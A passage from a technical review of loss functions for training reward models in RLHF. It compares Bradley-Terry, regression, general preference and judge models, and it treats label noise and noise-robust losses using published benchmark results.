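Each KL term measures how much a distribution differs from a prior meant to keep most factors weak or inactive. The aim is to remove factors such as length, which predict some preferences without causing them.

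The method raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's RewardBench score from 64.5 to 72.5 with 40,000 training comparisons. A strong 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's score rose only from 93.1 to 93.6, and the new version had also received additional training. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between the Gemma model's scores and answer length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Because the method changes the features and models uncertainty at the same time, these results don't show how much modeling uncertainty contributes. The method adds negligible computation.

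Duan and colleagues also used the 8-billion-parameter reward model to train two policies, and reported average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points across eight benchmarks. Both figures are wrong because of arithmetic errors in the baselines' averages. The individual benchmark scores give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points, and one trivia benchmark accounts for two-thirds of the 7.5-point gain.

### Scoring two answers together

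Raters may prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No single score can fit this cycle, because the three gaps always cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

The cycle requires all three gaps to be positive, which is impossible. A single score per answer can get at most two of the three pairs right. The pairwise logistic loss is lowest when all three answers score the same, which gives each a predicted 50% chance of beating any other.

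A model that predicts a distribution over ratings can represent a mild cycle of preferences. If answer A is equally likely to be rated 2, 4 or 9, B is equally likely to be rated 1, 6 or 8, and C is equally likely to be rated 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 5/9, or 56%. When the three ratings are independent, the least likely of the three wins can have a probability of at most about 62%. All three answers have a mean rating of 5, so the cycle disappears when the model outputs a single number.

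A network that reads both answers at once can represent any pattern of preferences, but it has practical drawbacks. Its verdict can depend on which answer comes first, and comparing K answers with one another takes on the order of K² passes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their general preference model. The network reads each answer separately and outputs a vector. With two coordinates per vector, the preference score of A over B is

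s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the answers changes only the sign of s(A, B). The probability that A wins is the sigmoid of s(A, B) instead of the sigmoid of the score gap. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the formula reduces to r_A − r_B, the score gap used in Bradley-Terry. If A, B and C instead lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, then s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) are all 0.87, and each answer beats the next 70% of the time. For longer vectors, s is a sum of several such terms, with weights that depend on the prompt.

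Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cyclic preferences they constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on attributes such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. They compare the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing, but such a model can get at most 67% right on cycles of three.

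On RewardBench, the vector model scored 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter base model, against 74.9 for Bradley-Terry. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6. Cyclic preferences can't explain these gains, since each test has only one chosen and one rejected answer. With the smaller base model, two coordinates were enough for most of the improvement. The gains may come from the vectors' fixed length, which limits the scores in a way that the plain pairwise loss doesn't.

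Best-of-n sampling and most reinforcement learning still need one number per answer, so Zhang and colleagues average each answer's preference scores against other answers from the policy. In the circular example, that average is zero for all three answers, so the cycle has no effect on training.

After three rounds of training, policies that used the general preference model beat GPT-4 Turbo more often than those that used Bradley-Terry on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark for chat models. They also wrote longer answers, which the benchmark's judge tends to favour. With a correction for length, the Bradley-Terry policies scored 1.4 to 4.5 points higher in all four pairings of model size and training method.

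*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends it to separate ordered preferences from cyclic ones. These results don't show how often real raters' preferences form cycles. HelpSteer2 can't be used to measure this because it has only two answers per prompt.

### Written verdicts

A language model can also read two answers and write which is better. Developers train it with next-token cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models:

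L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | prompt, both answers, earlier tokens)

where wₜ is token t of the target text. If the target is only "1" or "2", the sum has one term. Considering just these two tokens, the model's probability for "1" is σ(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the outputs that the softmax turns into probabilities. Training on a bare verdict is therefore almost the same as using the pairwise logistic loss on a network that reads both answers together.

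If the target also contains reasons, the verdict may be only one token in a hundred. Most of the loss then comes from the wording of the reasons, and a model can lower the loss substantially without choosing the better answer more often.

NVIDIA could test whether training on reasons helps because the HelpSteer2 raters had explained their preferences in writing. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues reached 90.0% on RewardBench by training on the verdict alone and 88.1% by training on the full justification. The second result used up to three justifications per pair, and without the extra justifications it fell to 86.1%. All their models with numerical outputs scored at least 91.5%. The written format doesn't itself prevent good results, since two 70-billion-parameter judges from other developers, trained on different data, scored 92.7% and 93.3%.

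Since 2025, several teams have trained judges by reinforcement learning. The judge writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its conclusion matches the label, so it doesn't have to reproduce a rater's wording. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes results for DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter models, which write a critique of each answer and then a score.

| Model output | RewardBench | PPE preferences | PPE correctness | RMB | Mean |
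|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Joint score for a pair | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Critique, before reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| Critique, after reinforcement learning | 86.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the judge's mean across the benchmarks by 1.1 points, which put it 1.3 points ahead of the model that predicts a single score. The judge was 11 points better on RMB but 7 points worse on PPE correctness, where the task is to identify correct solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and code. Without RewardBench, the judge's mean is 64.5 and the other model's is 64.3.

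Written reasoning is thus no longer the disadvantage it was in NVIDIA's experiment, but this comparison doesn't show that it clearly improves on a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* notes that judges trained by reinforcement learning often have trouble beating models with numerical outputs when computation is limited. The judges' results can improve with more computation at the time of judging, but a model that outputs a single score has no comparable way to use it.

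### Cost and use

Suppose a developer wants to choose among 16 answers. A model that outputs a spread, quantiles or rating probabilities needs 16 passes, the same as an ordinary reward model. The general preference model also needs 16, plus a little arithmetic on the vectors. A network that takes two answers at a time needs 120 passes to compare every pair, or 240 if it processes each pair in both orders to cancel the effect of position. A judge that writes 300 tokens about each answer generates 4,800 tokens.

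The extra outputs add little compute, but they often go unused. Benchmarks measure only which answer scores higher, so the distributional models above report their mean. Using the full distribution to compute that mean still improves accuracy. When the ordinal model reported its most likely rating instead of the mean, accuracy fell by 8.7 to 17.5 points, largely because many answers tied.

*RewardUQ* lists studies that use the predicted spread to subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards, discard uncertain samples, or choose the most informative pairs to send to human raters. These uses depend on the spread being accurate, but the paper finds that researchers have mostly adopted a single method without comparing it with others.

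A developer who wants a scale from verdicts has to construct one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) does this by fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to each evaluator's record of wins and losses. Each fit has its own zero point, so the ratings for one set of contestants can't be subtracted from those for another.

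## Head-to-head tests of the losses

A fair test of two losses would train the same network with each loss on the same prompts and answers, tune both with equal care, and repeat each run often enough to measure the effect of chance. Few published comparisons even use the same network, prompts and answers for both losses.

### Why most comparisons mislead

Leaderboards rank finished models, which differ in much more than their loss. In October 2024, NVIDIA's best reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 93.8, but NVIDIA's was 5.7 points behind on Chat-Hard, the category of difficult chat pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues split this category by who had supplied the reference labels. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the subsets labelled by people, but NVIDIA's was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on those labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's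 training data included judgements by GPT-4, so the gap probably comes more from the labels than from the loss.

The choice of base model can matter even more. Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 chat models on the HelpSteer2 ratings, all with squared error. Among the 19 models with at least 7 billion parameters, RewardBench scores ranged from 72.4 to 88.1.

Different losses have gradients of different sizes, so a learning rate that suits one may be wrong for another. Tuning the rate separately for each loss avoids this, but the best of several noisy scores is biased upwards. NVIDIA's team tried three learning rates per loss, tested up to four checkpoints from each run on RewardBench, and reported the highest of up to 12 scores for each loss. If 12 independent scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest would on average be about 0.8 points above the mean. Checkpoints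 from one run resemble each other, so the bias would be smaller than this, but many published differences between losses are no larger than 0.8 points.

RewardBench is also less precise than its total of 2,985 pairs would imply, because the overall score is an average of four categories and the two smallest, Chat and Chat-Hard, have only 358 and 456 pairs. For a model scoring about 93, the choice of test pairs alone gives a standard error of roughly 0.55 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 0.8 points if their mistakes are independent, and less if they fail on the same pairs. Random variation in training adds to this error, and most studies train each model only once, though *ResponseRank* uses 30 runs per method.

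### The matched test on HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 has ratings and preferences for the same answers, so Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could compare regression and pairwise training directly. They trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Squared error, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
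| Plain pairwise | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Pairwise with margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled pairwise | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The best regression model and the best pairwise model differed by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The plain pairwise model averaged 1.5 points below the best regression model, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. It was about 4 points worse on Chat-Hard and Safety but 2 points better on Reasoning. The five-attribute model scored lower than the helpfulness model, even though the team had chosen its attribute weights to maximise the RewardBench score.

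Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the label format and training approach do not matter much, as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The result for the scaled loss supports this, since it used the strength of each preference and beat the plain loss by 1.2 points on the same pairs. But the margin loss used the same strengths and brought no improvement, so how a loss uses the information must matter too. The researchers suggest that the margin loss puts too heavy a penalty on pairs that the model already orders correctly, whereas the scaled loss gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly.

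The regression models made two passes over about 20,300 rated answers, and the pairwise models made one pass over 6,766 pairs, so regression processed three times as many answers and used three times the compute. Longer pairwise training would not have closed the gap, because a second pass led to overfitting and a much higher validation loss. Training each approach for as long as suited it is a reasonable way to compare them in practice, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss formula.

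### Regression followed by pairwise training

The best results came from using both kinds of label in turn. The team took the helpfulness model, which scored 93.0, and trained it further on the preferences. The plain loss lowered the score to 92.7, the margin loss left it at 93.0 and the scaled loss raised it to 93.7. The team then extrapolated by multiplying the change in the weights during this second stage by 1.52, and reached 94.1. They had tried 28 factors, so part of the last 0.4-point gain may be luck.

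Two further runs help explain the gain. In one, the team derived the second-stage pairs from the HelpSteer2 ratings instead of the separate preference labels, and the model scored 92.9, no better than regression alone. The improvement therefore seems to come from new information in the preferences, not from the pairwise loss itself. In the other run, the team reversed the order of the stages, and the model scored only 92.2. Pairwise training had spread the scores over more than 30 points, so the regression stage, whose targets range from 0 to 4, began with very large errors.

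The gain is small, however. The team later learned that 42 of its roughly 10,000 prompts partly overlapped with prompts in RewardBench. Repeating the two-stage training without them gave 93.3 instead of 93.7, which is 0.3 points above regression alone. Removing so few prompts probably had little effect, so the drop also roughly indicates how much scores vary between runs. The way the labels were prepared had a larger effect. Keeping the samples on which raters disagreed widely lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and averaging all the annotations as well, instead of the three most similar, lowered it to 92.3.

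Zhang and colleagues minimise the sum of the two losses in a single stage, training one output of a network on preference pairs and several others on attribute ratings by squared error. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Skywork's pairs, together with HelpSteer2 ratings for answers that also appeared in those pairs. They tested it with best-of-n sampling on prompts from a different source, using up to 405 candidates and a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. The joint model selected better answers than a purely pairwise one. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models did worse than the pairwise model alone, because the separate regression model was weak.

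Using only the pairwise output of the joint model worked about as well as averaging all its outputs, so the ratings seem to help by improving the hidden states that the outputs share. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues prove that an answer's average attribute score is at least c times its pairwise score, minus a constant ε. But the theorem assumes hidden states of bounded norm, and under that assumption any two linear scores satisfy such an inequality if ε is large enough. The result is informative only when ε is small, which the theorem does not establish. The experiment also does not show whether the benefit comes from the regression loss or from the additional labels, since the pairwise baseline was not trained on the ratings.

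### A much larger gap on smaller models

Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same two datasets with their 40 models, which range from 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They tried ten learning rates for each combination of model and loss. Regression did better for 37 of the 40 models and averaged 75.6 on RewardBench, against 62.6 for the plain pairwise loss. This 13-point gap is nearly nine times the one in NVIDIA's test.

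They report that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, citing Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and suggest that it could disappear at 70 billion parameters, in line with NVIDIA's result. Their full results do not show this trend. The gap is 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which is below the average, and 15.8 points for Gemma-2-9B, which is above it.

| Base models | Number | Regression | Plain pairwise | Average gap |
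|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 86.5 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Falcon3-10B | 1 | 85.9 | 57.7 | 28.2 |

The gap averages 5.3 points for the nine models below 2 billion parameters and 17.1 points for the 19 with at least 7 billion. Falcon3-10B, the largest model in the study, has the widest gap. Model strength cannot explain most of the difference from NVIDIA's result.

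One possible explanation for the wider gap is ties. Ahrabian and colleagues note that the preference data excludes them, so regression has 50% more answers to train on. But NVIDIA excluded the same pairs, and it also trained for two passes with regression and only one with the pairwise loss. Neither difference can explain why the gap was so much wider in their test than in NVIDIA's, unless having less data harms smaller models far more.

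Other results suggest that small models can learn much more from HelpSteer comparisons than the 40-model study implies. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues trained a model of at most 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 with the plain pairwise loss, and it scored 83.7 on RewardBench. Ahrabian and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.7 with that loss and 83.2 with regression. The plain pairwise model in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, also trained on HelpSteer data, ordered about 85% of RewardBench pairs correctly.

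A more likely explanation is that many of the pairwise runs failed. RewardBench's Chat category contains mostly easy pairs, and every regression model scored at least 84.6% on it. With the pairwise loss, Falcon3-7B scored 50.6% and one Mistral model 56.7%, barely better than guessing. Ahrabian and colleagues also report much more overfitting and instability with this loss. At their batch size, one pass through the pairs is only about 106 updates, compared with about 635 for regression, which is little training for a new output layer. NVIDIA's pairwise training took only about 53 updates, so a short run can work, at least with a strong 70-billion-parameter model.

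Regression also benefited somewhat from the preference data, because the team tuned the attribute weights on the validation pairs. For the pairwise models, the team used those pairs only to select a checkpoint. The study is good evidence that pairwise training on a small dataset is easy to get wrong, but weak evidence that regression is 13 points better when both methods are trained properly.

### Skywork's test of eight losses

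*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared eight losses on about 80,000 curated pairs, using a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each loss uses only the information about which answer is better. Three were the plain, focal and hinge losses. Another three were a focal loss that gives every misordered pair full weight, a squared error that pulls each gap towards a fixed margin, and a cross-entropy loss that classifies answers one at a time. The last two change the plain loss slightly. One divides the gap by a constant (the temperature), and the other replaces the logarithm with a power function (the tempered log).

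| Loss | Overall | Chat | Mean of other three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pairwise | 93.8 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| With temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| Focal, full weight for errors | 93.4 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
| Squared error on the gap | 92.3 | 90.2 | 93.0 |
| Cross-entropy on single answers | 87.6 | 74.9 | 91.9 |

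Liu and colleagues conclude that the plain loss remains the best overall. But the top five losses are within 0.5 points of each other, about one standard error. When the team removed prompts that overlapped with RewardBench and retrained its two released models, the models' scores rose by 0.5 and 0.6 points, so a modest change to the data affected scores as much as the choice among these five losses.

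The plain loss's lead also comes entirely from the Chat category, where its 1.5-point advantage over the focal loss is about five pairs. In the other three categories combined, the temperature loss and both focal losses score higher. The temperature loss is useful for checking how large chance effects are. A model can undo the division by the temperature by multiplying all its scores by the same constant, so the temperature does not change which orderings the loss favours. It can only change the course of training, yet the Chat scores for the plain and temperature losses still differ by 1.5 points.

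The two lowest results are probably more than noise. Squared error on the gap is 1.5 points below the plain loss, and cross-entropy on single answers is 6.2 points below, mostly because its Chat score collapsed. Sun and colleagues had good results with classifiers, but they trained small models on fixed embeddings and simulated noisy raters. A single-answer classifier also needs one standard for all prompts, which may be hard to learn from a mixture of datasets with different kinds of answers.

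This is a fairly weak test of the alternative losses. The report lists a single learning rate for the 27-billion-parameter model and no values for the margins, temperature or focal exponent, so it is unclear how much each loss was tuned. About 73% of the pairs come from Magpie, a synthetic collection in which ArmoRM scored five answers per prompt and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. Such pairs tend to be clear-cut, so losses that concentrate on difficult pairs may have little advantage. The binary labels also discard ArmoRM's scores, so the experiment doesn't test losses that use ratings or preference strength.

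### Changing the data and keeping the loss

The same report shows that the data can matter more than the loss. With the plain loss and the same Gemma model, training on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs gave a RewardBench score of 88.1. Skywork's collection of 378,000 pairs gave 92.6, and the 80,000 pairs selected from it gave 93.8. This 5.7-point range is almost four times the difference between the plain loss and the second-worst loss in the test.

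*Skywork-Reward-V2* took this approach much further, training models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million curated pairs using only the plain loss. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters and used a modified loss. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also beat INF-ORM, averaging 75.2.

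The clearest evidence comes from the team's curation experiments, which kept the loss fixed. Over eight rounds of adding data, the average score rose only from 70.0 to 72.2 with the original labels. It reached 79.0 when the pipeline filtered out doubtful pairs, and 83.0 when it also reversed labels it classified as wrong. The team also trained one model on each of 39 public datasets, and the models' average scores ranged from 44.8 to 69.4.

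These results show that a reward model trained with the plain loss can reach the top of the benchmarks. The team did not train a model on the same 26 million pairs with any other loss, so the plain loss may not be the best choice for them. The pipeline also used pairwise reward models to decide which labels to keep, so the remaining data may suit the plain loss particularly well.

### Results on newer benchmarks

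The HelpSteer2 test, the 40-model study and Skywork's test of eight losses all rely on the original RewardBench, and a lead there may not carry over to other benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares the second version of Skywork's Gemma model with LDL-Reward and Dorka's quantile model, which both use the same base model with a modified loss.

| Model (Gemma 2, 27B) | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RMB | Mean of seven |
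|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, plain loss | 94.3 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| LDL-Reward | 95.0 | 72.5 | 67.9 | 71.0 |
| Quantile model | 94.4 | 76.7 | 53.4 | 65.0 |

Both modified models score higher than the plain one on RewardBench but lower on average. Liu and colleagues caution that this finding applies only to the Gemma series. Among models based on Llama 3.1 8B, a quantile model averaged 69.5, while Skywork's two plain models averaged 70.1 and 69.1. This is not a controlled test, because different teams trained the models with different recipes.

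Two controlled tests, Zhou and colleagues' experiment with judge scores and the comparison in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, included a newer benchmark, RM-Bench. In both, the best loss used more than the order of the answers, but it led by less than three points.

A change of architecture can confound a comparison of losses, as in *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for videos of robots. Replacing its Bradley-Terry loss with a prediction of which of two videos is better raised Kendall's τ, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.325 to 0.655. But the Bradley-Terry version scores each video separately, while the new version reads both together and can compare them directly. The new version's binary cross-entropy is also a logistic loss on a preference, like the Bradley-Terry loss. The gain is therefore more likely to come from reading the videos together than from the change of loss.

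| Study | Data | Losses | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | HelpSteer2 ratings and preferences | Squared error; plain, margin and scaled pairwise | Best versions nearly equal (93.0 and 92.7); 93.7 in two stages | Single runs, with checkpoints chosen on the test benchmark |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | The same, with 40 smaller models | Squared error; plain pairwise | Regression 13 points ahead on average | Many pairwise runs close to chance on easy pairs |
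| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | About 80,000 curated pairs | Eight losses on binary preferences | Plain loss first, top five within 0.5 points | No repeated runs, and little sign of tuning for each loss |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 26 million curated pairs | Plain pairwise | Average of 85.8 on seven benchmarks | No other loss trained on the same pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Skywork pairs and HelpSteer2 ratings | Pairwise and squared error, jointly and separately | Joint training best in best-of-n sampling | Pairwise baseline had fewer labels |
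| *Robometer* | Robot videos | Bradley-Terry; cross-entropy on a joint verdict | Joint verdict ranked videos better | Architecture changed along with the loss |

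## How each loss handles wrong and conflicting labels

Two raters can label the same pair in opposite ways because one made a mistake, such as misreading an answer, or because they want different things, such as detail and brevity. Mistakes should influence a reward model as little as possible, but differences in taste are information about the people it serves. The pairwise logistic loss treats both alike. Its error term can represent a rater's haste or, as in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), a private utility that differs from person to person.

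Asking raters the same question twice helps to separate mistaken labels from real disagreement between raters. In Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment, raters often contradicted their own earlier preferences and agreed with one another even less, so both problems were probably present. Most preference datasets don't include repeated questions.

### How many labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a classifier assigns low probability. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP, a dataset drawn from Reddit. The last two figures are unlikely to be error rates. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, so the paper's 321,600 samples are presumably single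 answers marked chosen or rejected. Whether an answer was chosen depends on the answer it was compared with, so a classifier given only one of the two will assign low probability to many correct labels.

Agreement between labelers is a more direct measure of label noise. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own raters on about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons. If every pair had a right answer and both sides made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be wrong about 25% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a lower range, 5% to 20%, as typical, but some of the disagreement in HH-RLHF surely reflects differences in taste.

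Raters are also poor at catching wrong labels afterwards. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and then justify their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the rejected answer as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the rejected answer with reasons drawn from its text.

Some apparent label noise can't be random. In two datasets of simulated robot-hand movements, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the reference reward 55% and 60% of the time. Random labels would contradict it about 50% of the time, so the raters were probably applying a different standard.

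### The penalty on a contradicted label

Suppose the model correctly scores one answer 5 points above another, but the label is reversed. The gap Δ is the score of the answer labeled better minus the score of the other, so here it is −5. The table shows how each loss grows as Δ becomes more negative, and its gradient at four values of Δ.

| Loss | Growth of the penalty | Δ = −5 | Δ = −2 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 |
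|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | Linear | −0.993 | −0.881 | −0.119 | −0.007 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | Linear | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error on the gap, target 1 | Quadratic | −12 | −6 | +2 | +8 |
| Sigmoid | Ceiling of 1 | −0.007 | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.007 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Linear | −0.893 | −0.781 | −0.019 | +0.093 |
| 10% random answers | Ceiling of 3.0 | −0.107 | −0.601 | −0.112 | −0.006 |
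| Corrected for 10% flips | Linear | −1.118 | −1.006 | −0.244 | −0.132 |

Squared error gives wrong labels the most influence. With ratings from 0 to 4 the damage is limited, because a prediction within the scale can be at most 4 points from the label, but the gap between two answers' scores has no such limit. The logistic and hinge losses limit the size of each label's gradient to 1. The sigmoid loss, σ(−Δ), has a gradient near zero when the model's scores strongly disagree with the label. This happens even when the label is correct, so a model that initially scores some pairs in the wrong order by a wide margin may never learn from them.

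### Smoothing, random answers and known error rates

Label smoothing assumes that a share ε of all labels is wrong. It is the soft-label loss with the same probability, 1 − ε, for every pair, so its minimum is at Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, the loss penalizes any increase in the gap beyond 2.20, even if every label agrees. But smoothing hardly weakens the effect of a wrong label. At Δ = −5, the gradient is −0.893, compared with −0.993 without smoothing.

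Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead built an error rate into their model of the rater. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the probability of the observed choice becomes

P = 0.9 · σ(Δ) + 0.05

People sometimes choose the wrong answer even when the difference is obvious, but the Bradley-Terry model gives such errors a probability near zero. Keeping the predicted probability of every label at 5% or higher allows for these errors and limits the loss on any label to −log 0.05, or about 3.0.

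The two methods move the gap in opposite directions. If 75% of raters prefer A, the best gap is 1.10 under the plain loss, 0.85 with smoothing and 1.25 with the random-answer model. Smoothing leads to less confident predictions, while the random-answer model treats some of the dissent as mistakes, which implies a clearer preference for A. The random-answer model sets no upper limit on the gap when 95% or more of the labels agree, but it does limit how far a few wrong labels can pull a large gap down.

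A third method corrects the loss for a known flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula for direct policy training, and it applies equally to a reward model:

L = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) − ε · ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

where ℓ is the plain logistic loss. Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. For a single label, though, the gradient with ε = 0.1 is σ(Δ) − 1.125, which never shrinks below 0.125 in size. A network that can memorise its training pairs will therefore widen their gaps faster than under the plain loss. The correction is sound only when the model has to average over many similar pairs.

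There is little evidence that assuming an error rate helps. Christiano and colleagues tested removing several parts of their method, but they don't list a test that removes the assumed error rate. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) added a constant chance of a random answer to its models of 1,812 human preferences and found no improvement in held-out loss.

### What random flips do to the plain loss

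Wu trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF with the plain pairwise loss, after reversing up to half of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score gap was more sensitive. For the smaller model, it halved once about 16% of labels were wrong, and for the larger model, once about 33% were.

A calibrated model should show much the same contrast, though Wu treats it as damage that accuracy fails to reveal. If 95% of raters would prefer A and 16% of labels are then reversed at random, the share favouring A falls to 81% and the ideal score gap falls from 2.94 to 1.42, but A still ranks first. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also found that noise need not change what a model eventually learns. With Bradley-Terry noise reversing 33.6% of 300,000 labels, results followed the same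 trend as without noise, though less tightly.

People mislabel close pairs most often, so real mistakes are less evenly spread than uniform flips. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The gradients alone would suggest the opposite, because a wrong label on a clear pair produces a larger gradient. Both networks showed this pattern, so tests with uniform flips may make reward models look more robust than they are.

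### Tests of noise-robust losses

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, explain why the sigmoid loss tolerates random flips. It is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) equals a constant K. If a share ε of labels is reversed, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) + ε · ℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(Δ) + εK

Flips therefore only shrink the loss and add a constant, so the same model minimises it as long as ε is below one half. Unlike the corrected logistic loss, this method doesn't require knowing ε. However, the loss can't be used to measure how strong a preference is, because an infinite reward gap minimises it for a majority of any size.

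Nishimori and colleagues extend the guarantee to one-sided errors, but it requires label flips to be unrelated to what the answers contain. Their example is a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. This rater gives the same labels whether GPT-4's answers are truly better in 60% of cases or in all of them, so no loss can distinguish the two situations.

Their first test used pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit as the better "answer". With 30% of labels reversed, accuracy was 66.2% for the logistic loss, 66.5% for hinge, 80.9% for sigmoid and 82.2% for ramp, another bounded loss. The networks trained for 100 passes over the data, which gave those using the logistic loss ample time to memorise wrong labels, whereas reward models usually train for only one pass.

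A second test trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model directly on the preferences in a single pass, without a reward model. On UltraFeedback, reversing 40% of the labels lowered the policy's win rate from 60.3% to 55.5% with the logistic loss, and from 63.3% to 60.7% with the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss already led by 3.0 points before any labels were reversed, more than half of its final 5.2-point lead. Label smoothing (54.4%) and the corrected loss (55.2%) did no better than the plain logistic loss, even though the corrected loss used the true error rate.

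Other methods try to identify wrong labels and exclude them from training. Pan and colleagues match labels to predictions in the way that gives the lowest total penalty. The penalty for a match combines the distance between two answers' embeddings with the mismatch between label and prediction. They leave out a set share of labels with the highest penalties, so these don't affect training. A developer needs a rough estimate of the error rate to set that share.

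The experiment compared this method with ordinary training and 15 existing methods on single-answer labels, some of which had been reversed. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each method's predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Loss corrected for estimated flip rates | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
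| Selection by mismatch alone | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| Selection by mismatch and embeddings | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Ignoring suspicious labels helped much more than correcting the loss, but R² overstates the benefit. Randomly flipped labels pull predictions towards the middle, which lowers R² even when the order of the answers is unchanged. The experiment also used small networks on frozen embeddings and no pairwise loss. Still, the result fits what Skywork's developers found. They made large gains by filtering and reversing doubtful labels while keeping the plain loss.

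*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) applies a milder version of the idea to direct policy training by weakening the updates from pairs with fragile margins. It reports better results than dedicated noise-robust methods when labels are flipped, whether at random or depending on answer length. Sun and colleagues' single-answer classifiers and the ordinal model from *Beyond Binary Preferences* also show robustness to flipped labels.

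### Why a second pass can hurt

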